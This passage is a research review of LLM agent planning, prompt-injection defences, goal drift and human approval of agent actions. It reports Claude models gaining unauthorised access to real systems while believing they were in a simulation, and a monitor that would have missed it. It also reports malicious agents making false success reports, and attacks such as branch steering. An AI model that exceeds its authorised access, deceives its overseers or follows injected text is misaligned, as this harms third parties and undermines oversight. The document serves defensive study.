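All the agents solved nearly every problem, so the choice depends on how bad a failed attempt is compared with a model call. With good statistics, the bold agent made about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious one but failed about 1.5 more times per problem. These averages imply that the bold agent is better than the cautious one only if a failure is less bad than about 1.2 model calls. Without statistics, the limit is about 0.2 calls. The mixed agent is the best of all if a failure is as bad as about 0.7 to 1.5 calls.

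A failure did very little harm here, because the agent stayed in the same room. Booking the wrong non-refundable flight would cost far more than a model call.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the 40% saving combines the value of the information with the value of acting on it boldly. The researchers didn't test an agent that used the statistics to decide which door to check first but still planned only on what it had seen.

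In the second test, agents moved household objects between rooms whose layout and contents they had to discover. General knowledge helped, since a plate is more likely to be in a kitchen than a bathroom. Among agents that wrote their actions directly, the bold one again made fewer calls but failed more often. With Qwen3.8-27B, it averaged 3.67 calls and 2.67 failures per problem, compared with 5.89 calls and 0.14 failures for the cautious one.

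Exploring first can also make a plan easier to carry out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed more of their subgoals after exploring a website and replanning once. The new plans were less similar to human plans than the old ones were, so similarity to a human plan may be a poor guide to whether a plan works.

### Treating probabilities as facts

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that wrote a formal description of the rooms and passed it to a conventional planning program. When the bold versions received statistics, they included many of the likely connections in the description as if they had seen them, especially those with high probabilities.

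The format partly forced them to do this, since the description must either include a connection or leave it out. An agent that has to commit to one map may reasonably choose the most likely one. The danger is that the plan doesn't record how uncertain each connection is. If a route depends on three independent connections that each exist 83% of the time, the whole route exists only about 57% of the time (0.83³).

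Giving Gemini-3-Flash statistics also increased how often it contradicted information it already had, from 0.47 to 0.79 times per problem. In some cases, it put back a connection because the statistics made it likely, even though it had already found that the connection was missing. An agent that reads that a hotel usually has rooms could similarly assume one is available just after seeing on the hotel's site that there are none.

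The statistics in this test were exactly right on average, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems. They didn't measure how agents perform when the statistics are wrong, but agents that rely on the statistics this heavily would probably do worse.

### Choosing one step at a time without looking ahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step agents fail on long tasks because they choose whatever looks best now. They model such an agent as a greedy policy, which picks the action a with the highest immediate score û in the current state s:

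π(s) = the action a that maximises û(s, a)

They prove three results about this kind of policy:

- It can do arbitrarily badly. If action a scores higher than action b, there is some environment in which a leads to nothing and b leads to a reward as large as you like.
- Keeping several of the best-looking routes open doesn't solve the problem, because enough attractive dead ends can crowd out the good route at the first step.
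- In some environments where every greedy policy earns nothing, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route.

These are worst cases, and they allow a score that leaves out all later consequences. A score that accounted for those consequences would avoid the traps, just as the right terminal cost lets an MPC controller plan only one step ahead. Experiments are needed to determine how well language models judge the later consequences of a step.

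Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. They identified traps, or first steps that looked good but led somewhere bad. Their method, FLARE, is a form of receding-horizon replanning. It simulates routes three steps ahead, has a language model compare them, takes one step and plans again. The last column of the table shows results for one set of questions, CWQ, averaged over four models and two harnesses.

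| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error | Correct on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Several best-looking routes | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the agent into the trap. This suggests that the first choice caused most of the difference between the strategies.

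FLARE also succeeded on 77.8% of household tasks, compared with 61.3% for the step-by-step ReAct design and 73.5% for a similar search that committed to its whole plan. Replanning may explain part of FLARE's lead over the similar search, but FLARE also searches more efficiently. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without an explicit search, so training can apparently teach some of the same foresight.

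Otani and colleagues found that agents can replan rarely without losing accuracy. Their full-plan agent also had to think ahead, because it wrote out the route to the answer before starting, so both results make sense if looking ahead matters more than how often the agent replans. But FLARE needs to simulate its actions, which is easy in a network of known facts but not on an airline's website.

### Seeing evidence without using it

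Agents often fail to take new information into account, although the comparison so far has assumed that they do. In the room tests by Huang and colleagues, the cautious DeepSeek agent that wrote formal descriptions failed mainly because it did not update its own location. After it had moved to another room and received an observation of that room, its description still placed it in the old one.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the agents' working environments. On command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On tasks involving everyday apps, they saw a description of a command that would give them the full solution in over 90% of runs, but used the command in fewer than 7%. More reasoning helped on the command-line tasks but not on the app tasks.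 An agent might avoid using a provided solution because doing so could count as cheating, so these figures probably overstate how much useful information agents overlook.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines real errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the mistaken belief or faulty result. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

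More observations don't necessarily help. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found that agents in simulated environments could keep a false belief after feedback contradicted it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played games, and their belief updates strayed further from the rules of probability as the rounds went on. Good's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that another observation will help these agents.

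### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In one serious case, Anthropic's Claude models were told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents. Anthropic described three of these in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and at first attributed them mostly to the models' belief that everything was simulated.

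In September, Anthropic revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong signs that they were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident.

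The model received fresh observations after every action, so a lack of information wasn't the problem. Its stated belief didn't fully explain the problem either. At one point in the record, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the system was real and had the model continue from there. The model then said the system might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original target only when told outright in a message that the system was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

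Earlier actions seem to have made the model more likely to keep going. When a reminder about which systems it was allowed to touch was the last thing in its input, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped 40% of the time. This suggests a form of re-anchoring in which the harness repeats the user's limits just before each important action, using a few tokens and none of the user's time.

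Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this, the model went ahead much less often. It had the facts about the world right but misunderstood what people had asked for, so observing the target more would not have helped.

The copies that saw each result separately suggest another safeguard. A harness could show important observations to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. But a fresh copy might mistake a good simulation for reality, and the 79% figure doesn't show how often it would.

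Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on automated grading. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

### Which tasks suit which policy

| Task | Policy the evidence favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tools that report their failures | Full plan, with a new plan after a failure | Equal accuracy for fewer tokens in the tests by Otani and colleagues |
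| A long task with changing conditions | Look at every step, but revise the plan less often | Crafter scores from Paglieri and colleagues |
| Hidden facts, good statistics and harmless failures | Assume the likely facts and replan when wrong | About 40% fewer calls in the tests by Huang and colleagues |
| Hidden facts and costly failures | Plan only on what the agent has observed | Far fewer failed attempts in the same tests |
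| Early choices with delayed effects | Look several steps ahead before each action | Trap and recovery rates from Wang, Wu and colleagues |

The evidence is weakest for actions that can't be undone, because the question-answering agents only read data and a blocked move between rooms did no damage. The argument for caution with irreversible actions is based on the harm a failure could do and on older results, such as FF-Replan's trouble with exploding blocks.

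The choice of models also limits these findings. Wang, Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, and Paglieri and colleagues used mainly Llama models, all from 2024. The other two studies used newer models, but mostly small or inexpensive ones. A stronger model should write better plans, which would reduce the harm from instability and might make frequent replanning less harmful. It might also guess hidden facts more accurately, which would favour bolder plans. The ranking of the policies could therefore change in either direction. But Mythos 5 was far more capable than any of the Llama models, and it still failed to act on evidence that it could recognise when shown that evidence alone.

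## Can an agent replan without being steered by what it reads?

The Claude models in Anthropic's security incidents gave too little weight to what they observed. Prompt injection exploits the opposite weakness, in which an agent obeys text that a stranger wrote. If an agent replans after every observation, such text can influence every decision. Several research groups have tried to limit this influence while keeping the benefits of replanning, mostly by restricting what the planning model receives.

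### Why replanning increases exposure

A language model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, because it receives both as text. In a step-by-step agent, a malicious instruction on a hotel's web page can affect every later action while it stays in the transcript.

Suppose that each reading of outside text carries a 1% chance of a successful injection, and that the readings are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 readings is

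1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or 39.5%, compared with 9.6% for ten readings.

Real readings aren't independent. Most pages contain no attack, and 50 pages from one honest site may carry almost no risk. The same model also reads every page, so an attack that fails once will often fail again. With a 1% chance of a successful attack on each reading, the total risk over 50 readings could range from 1%, if the attacks always succeed or fail together, to 50%, if no two ever succeed in the same run. An attacker who can see what failed and try something else may also raise the chance of success on each reading.

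In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, attacks departed far from the simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have passed that level by the eighth. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so how often an agent reads new content may matter less than where it is working.

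The risk comes from outside text reaching a model that can act on it. If ordinary software checks a fare a hundred times and compares it with a stored number, the agent is no more exposed to injected instructions than if it had checked once.

### Writing the program before reading anything

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. Plan-then-execute applies part of this principle by having the agent choose its actions before it reads that text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the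 recipient. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the agent only the tool it needs for the current step, so that it can't send email while it is reading the calendar.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the list of calls with a computer program and splits the work between two models. For a user who wants a room in Boston for less than $200 a night, it would work as follows:

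1. A trusted planner model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a program that fetches the hotel's page, extracts the price, and reserves a room if the price is below $200.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the page.
3. The interpreter gives the page to a second, quarantined model and asks for the price. This model has no tools.
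4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, which the planner never sees.
5. The interpreter compares the variable with 200 and either reserves the room or stops.

If the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the guest's card details somewhere, the instruction may well affect the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be a value for the price. The program contains no step that sends card details, and nothing on the page can add one.

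### What a fixed program leaves exposed

The page can still supply a false price. If the room costs $290 and the page leads the quarantined model to answer "190", the program will reserve the room. Security researchers say that such a program protects its control flow (which actions can run and under what conditions) but not its data flow (the values that pass through it). An attacker can still influence the arguments of permitted calls and which of the planner's branches runs. In the calendar example, hostile text can change the body of the email to the boss.

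CaMeL limits some of this by recording where each value came from and checking rules before each tool call. A rule could stop the program from sending card details to an address found on a web page. But such rules need tools with a clear meaning. It is easy to write a rule for "send email", but harder to write one for a click at a certain point on a screen, which might open a menu or delete a file.

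The design also does not help if the hostile text is in the request itself, for example because the user pasted a paragraph from a web page.

Isolation also makes agents less useful. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that on office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 41.5% to zero but completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at planning instead of the usual ten, but they cite a figure of only about 35% from CaMeL's designers.

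### Planning for every possible screen

Hiding results from the planner should hurt performance most when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless adapted CaMeL for this task. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a browser already being open or a cookie notice covering the page. At each stage, the program has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks the description against the planner's predictions, and then acts.

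These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches in programs for tasks with well-defined tools. About half of each program consisted of fallback steps that went unused in a given run.

On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 28.4% in one attempt and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts. To use the five-attempt approach, someone would have to recognise the successful attempt, and a failed one might already have changed something. Foerster and colleagues also report that isolation improved a small model's overall score from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the isolated version had three attempts at each task. With one attempt, its score works out at about 22%.

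Another version called the planner again before every action but still hid what the agent had observed. On 60 tasks, it solved 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% in at least one of five attempts. The version with a single plan solved 41.7% and 65.0%, using about a sixteenth as many tokens. Replanning often doesn't help much if the planner learns almost nothing new between plans.

Having so many branches also gives an attacker more opportunities. Foerster and colleagues call it "branch steering" when misleading content on the screen makes the program take a branch that suits the attacker. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but some attacks got past each defence.

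### One short program at a time

A planner could look at the screen before every step if the software first hid the parts that strangers can write. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Secure-CUA*. In their example, a shopkeeper asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The review might contain an instruction to change the product's title instead.

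The software covers the review with a labelled placeholder but leaves the shop's own buttons and field names visible. The planner then writes a short program, called an action transaction, that produces a single action. The program specifies in advance what to ask about the hidden region, what type of answer to accept, and how to use the answer. Here, the program requests the review's text and types it into the description field. An isolated model reads the review, and the software inserts the text only after another model finds the field on the masked screen. The planner sees the next screen with the inserted text still hidden and writes another transaction.

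An answer can affect the action only in ways the planner has already allowed. If the planner asks whether a review is positive, a hostile review can cause the wrong answer, but it can't add a new question or make the agent click a button the planner hasn't allowed.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 tasks on simulated websites five times with each of three models. Their protected agent succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for a CaMeL-style agent that wrote one program for the whole task. The gap between the protected and undefended agents varied widely. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the protected agent did 20.4 percentage points better on one site, but with Claude Opus 5 it did as much as 13.4 points worse.

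The gap between 53.55% and 13.17% probably overstates the value of planning one step at a time, because the CaMeL-style agent always used GPT-5, a model from 2025, as its planner, while the other agents used newer models. Still, much of the gap may exist because the new agent's planner can see most of the screen.

These runs included no attacks, so the case for the agent's security depends on a proof. The proof assumes that the software labels as untrusted every region an attacker could control. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labelling rules by hand for each site, and a missed region would expose the planner to attack. The protected agent took about three times as long as the undefended one, though it used only 10% more tokens.

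### Replanning from a list of failure codes

An agent that replans after a failure usually needs to know what went wrong, and an attacker can hide instructions in the explanation. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in teams of agents, where a planner divides a task among agents that browse the web, read files or write code. The paper assumes one of the agents may be malicious.

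In their system, an agent that fails reports the reason by choosing a code from a fixed list, such as "information not found", "input artifact absent" or "endpoint access denied", and can't explain it in its own words. The planner sees only these codes, the original task, and its own record of the plan. It can repair the plan with seven operations, including rerunning a step, reassigning it to another agent, and inserting a new step. Software then checks that the repaired plan uses only permitted tools and passes data only to permitted agents.

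Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks that an agent can't finish without changing its initial plan. They combined these with 14 attacker goals and ran 820 attacks and 70 ordinary runs for each system and model. The table shows the percentage of attacks blocked, followed by the percentage of ordinary runs completed.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, replans at every step | 35.0 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 78.6 | 50.1 / 84.3 |
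| Fixed rules about who may act and when | 69.8 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 34.3 | 78.7 / 54.3 |
| Kaer with failures explained in free text | 75.7 / 74.3 | 76.3 / 60.0 | 72.3 / 51.4 |
| Kaer with failure codes | 92.3 / 64.3 | 88.0 / 65.7 | 79.9 / 41.4 |

The last two rows give the most direct evidence that the form of the feedback matters. Both systems replan after a reported failure with the same repair operations, but one planner reads a free-text explanation and the other reads a code. Codes blocked more attacks with all three models. Their effect on ordinary tasks is less clear, because free text helped with two models and hurt with the third, and there were only 14 different tasks.

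Most of the remaining attacks avoided replanning. The malicious agent reported success and put hostile text in its output, which another agent read and followed. In other cases, it did no work and reported that it had finished. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these false reports succeeded in 34% of attempts against Kaer but never against the undefended system, whose planner read every reply and detected the missing work. Hiding observations from the planner can therefore remove the evidence it needs to detect a failure.

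Mallick and colleagues tried to recover some of this evidence by using a separate model call to check each output. If the check finds a problem, it can only replace the reported "success" with one or more of the existing failure codes. Hostile text that fools the checker can therefore only get the output accepted, as would have happened without the check, or trigger codes that the malicious agent could have reported itself. When the malicious agent always reported success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT-5.6 models. With DeepSeek, it also raised the number of ordinary task runs completed from 29 to 38 out of 70, because that model's honest agents often reported success by mistake.

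An attacker can still choose codes for their likely effect. For example, a malicious agent might repeatedly report missing input, hoping the planner will give it another agent's results. The policies restrict which results it can receive, and each report counts toward a fixed limit on repairs.

### Replanning from error messages

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply similar limits to a web agent called Baya. Before Baya visits a site, a model writes a complete program for the task and tests it against imitation responses. Separate software then runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, the model receives an error message, such as one naming an invalid search field, and can revise the program up to three times. The message must come from the site's trusted code and contain nothing that users or other third parties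 wrote.

On 581 tasks with three models, Baya, which plans in advance, averaged 77.8%. A step-by-step agent with the same set of website operations averaged 66.7%, and one that used only a browser averaged 55.1%. But with two of the three models, the step-by-step agent did better than Baya on a shop's administration pages.

In the security tests, no attack influenced Baya's actions. Attacks influenced the step-by-step agents in 16.2% of cases when the agents had the extra operations and 25.5% when they had only a browser. These figures count any move towards the attacker's goal. Attacks achieved the goal itself in at most 5.6% of cases for any combination of agent, model and site.

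Baya needs a detailed catalogue of what each website can do, and Chow and colleagues built theirs by hand. Baya took an average of 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the step-by-step agent with the same operations. They still recommend step-by-step agents for sites that change often, tasks that require exploration, and work across many websites.

In 98% of runs, no language model read the website's content, because ordinary code could do the filtering and counting. Code that sorts hotels by price can still receive a false price, but it can't follow instructions written in the website's text.

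### How much an observation can carry

These designs differ in how often the planner runs and in how much untrusted information can reach it each time.

| Design | When the planner runs | What it learns from untrusted sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step agent | Before every action | Everything the agent reads |
| CaMeL for computer use | Once | Nothing |
| Secure-CUA | Before every action | The effects of its actions on the trusted part of the screen |
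| Kaer | After a failed step | Failure codes |
| Baya | After a failed run, up to three times | That the run failed, and an error message from trusted code |
| Twin Agent | Before every action | A hint of 100 or 200 characters |

How often an agent replans is, by itself, a poor guide to its risk of being steered. Secure-CUA's planner runs before every action but never reads a stranger's text, whereas an ordinary agent may read an entire hostile page the only time it replans.

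An agent in Kaer can report any combination of 12 conditions, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different messages. A 100-character hint made only of lower-case letters and spaces allows 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³. Most of those would be gibberish, but some would be clear instructions. Kaer's designers decided in advance what each code means, so even a long series of codes contains nothing the planner could read as a new order.

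The last design in the table is Hu and colleagues' own. An "explore" agent reads the untrusted text but can't take any important action. At each step, it sees what a "safe" agent has done so far and sends that agent a short hint about what to do next. As Hu and colleagues raised the limit on the hint from 50 to 200 characters, the safe agent solved more tasks, but attacks also succeeded more often.

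Hu and colleagues' results also show that how often the safe agent receives hints still matters. They used an automated search to find hints that might persuade it to do something harmful, and forced the explore agent to pass them on. In single-step tests, none of these hints worked. Over complete tasks, in which the safe agent could receive a hint at every step, 11 of 232 attacks succeeded (4.7%). When they reran those 11 attacks five times each, none succeeded again. Chance therefore seems to have played a part, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

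These limits need not apply to the user's messages. If the software knows which text came from the user, the planner can still read that text in full, as it does in Soteria.

### When the details are the task

For open-ended work, the planner may need the information that a narrow channel removes. On 6 of its 14 tasks, Kaer completed few runs with either GPT-5.6 model. Most of these six tasks required a detail that the agents discovered along the way, such as where some data was stored. The code "information not found" indicates that the data is missing, but not that a file points to another place to look.

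The problem is worse in software engineering, because a programmer often learns what to do next from a bug report or a failed test. Hu and colleagues tested agents that fix bugs described in public reports, which anyone can write, by adding hostile instructions to the reports.

| Agent, using GPT-5.2 | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Isolated, with no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
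| Isolated, with hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The isolated agent fixed nothing because it never learned what the bug was. Receiving a hundred characters per step was enough to restore its performance, so a narrow channel can support at least some open-ended work if the sender knows what the planner needs next.

However, this result covers a favourable case, in which only the bug report was untrusted and the safe agent could read all the code and the output of every command. An agent that also had to treat the code as untrusted would have to get much more information through its hints. The defence also relies on a model that resists short attacks and a detector that catches most of them. The zero in the table was measured against fixed attacks, and the 4.7% against attacks designed for this system. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, whereas the designs in which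 outside text never reaches the planner do.

In some tasks, the outside text is itself the instruction, as when a user asks an agent to read an email from their boss and do whatever it says. Chow and colleagues say their agent can't do such tasks safely. An earlier analysis they cite found no tasks of this kind in the benchmark they used, so Baya's high score is little evidence of how often real users make such requests. When a task turns out to need something the program doesn't allow, Chow and colleagues suggest that the agent stop, explain the problem, and let the user change the request. The new instruction then comes from a person, but this makes the agent safer only if that person notices when a request in the email looks wrong.

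## How often people can usefully be asked what they want

An agent that never checks back with its user has to rely on its initial instructions. Over a long run, its actions can move away from those instructions even though nobody has changed them, which researchers call goal drift. Asking the user more often may not be enough to prevent this, because people approve most of what an agent shows them and agents don't always handle the answers well.

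### Goal drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its holdings low. Simulated staff and investors then sent emails arguing for profits instead, but never told the agent to change its goal. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some extent. Instructing the agent, in a few added sentences, to pursue only its assigned goal sharply reduced the drift.

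The agents had more trouble in another version of the task, where they had to pursue profits first and switch to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. They were also worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading.

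Transcript length doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they filled that phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

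Newer models resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. An agent that takes over a half-finished task from a weaker one may therefore inherit the weaker agent's mistakes about the goal.

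### Restating the goal

Anthropic's tests after its security incidents suggested that a harness can help by repeating the user's limits just before an important action. Wording also matters for some models. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting, but most other models improved little or not at all.

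Editing an agent's original instructions may not be enough to change its goal. Menon and colleagues replaced the goal at the top of the transcript partway through a run, without sending the agent a new message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. If a traveller moves a trip to the 13th, the harness should probably correct the date in the instructions and also send the agent a new message about the change.

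Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift can level off without any intervention. They had three open models play customers with set goals and measured the gap D between each model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation. They then fitted the change in the gap from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and D settles at −a/b. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model, though drift sometimes resumed afterwards. This is weak evidence about long tasks, because the conversations were short and a reply can serve the goal even if GPT-4.1 wouldn't have given it.

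Sometimes an agent breaks an instruction because the harness has deleted it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a standing rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and then had a model summarise the transcript to save space. Across seven models, no agent broke the rule while it was visible, but agents broke it in 30% of runs after the summary. Putting the rule back after each summary took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero.

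Summaries in this test were limited to 15 words, and the rule survived 23% of the time. When Chen allowed 300 words, it survived 88% of the time. Rules in the system message (the developer's instructions at the start of the transcript) were safe because harnesses normally preserve that message, but standing instructions from the user were not. A harness should therefore keep a separate record of what the user has asked for.

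Reminders won't prevent every failure. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered, and these failures had no clear link to how full the transcript was. An agent also can't learn from a reminder that the user has changed their mind.

### Approval fatigue

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of whole plans. Most single commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts.

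Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may have come from differences between people, since testers who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

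The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and promotes longer uninterrupted runs as a benefit.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that the automated check lets 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a bad action can't do much harm.

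Prompting people too often also leads them to turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

### What an inattentive answer is worth

The off-switch game shows what these rates could mean for an agent deciding whether to ask. In the earlier example, an action was worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Suppose that people refuse 3% of good actions and miss 86.4% of bad ones. Asking is then worth

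0.6 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.4 × 20 × 0.864 ≈ −1.1

This is better than acting at once, which is worth −2, but worse than dropping the action, which is worth 0. Asking would be worthwhile here only if people caught at least 27% of the bad actions.

The answer depends on the share of actions that are bad. The last column of the table shows a check that blocks 89% of bad actions and 0.4% of good ones. The 0.4% figure comes from a test of an earlier version of the check, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

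| Share of actions that are bad | Act at once | Ask a person | Drop the action | Use the automated check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −2.0 | −1.1 | 0 | 5.1 |

Without the automated check, asking people is the best choice only if between about 10% and 36% of the proposed actions are bad. Below that range, people do more harm by wrongly refusing good actions than they prevent by stopping the few bad ones. Above it, they approve so many bad actions that the agent would do better to drop every proposed action.

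These figures don't account for the disruption each question causes. They also count all of the 3% of actions that users refused as good, although some were probably bad. The size of the possible harm also matters. If a bad action could wipe out a company's records, even a small chance that someone would stop it might justify asking.

### Experienced users interrupt more

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions from before the change of default, people approved fewer actions one by one as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user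 and the agent's next stop.)

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent's work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action in advance has less reason to interrupt later. But the study didn't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

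On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to ask for approval or confirmation.

A question that offers a choice is harder to answer without reading. A traveller can approve a hotel booking by reflex, but can't just say "yes" when the agent asks which of the company's two Boston offices they are visiting. However, the agent has to notice what it doesn't know before it can ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

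### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Even if people answer every question carefully, an agent that learns what they want bit by bit may do worse than one that is told everything at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models tested scored an average of 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once.

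Most of this loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). When the instructions came in pieces, the good runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess the missing details and offer a full answer too early, and they kept building on that answer after the user had supplied the real details.

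Repeating the instructions helped, but didn't remove the problem. The table shows GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks.

| How the user gives the instructions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All at once | 93.0 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |
| In pieces, repeating everything so far in each message | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with a full summary at the end | 76.6 |

Laban and colleagues call the final summary unrealistic because a chatbot can't predict which message will be the last. But an agent that books travel can detect when it is about to pay, so it could collect the user's instructions into one list at that point and check the booking against it.

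Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

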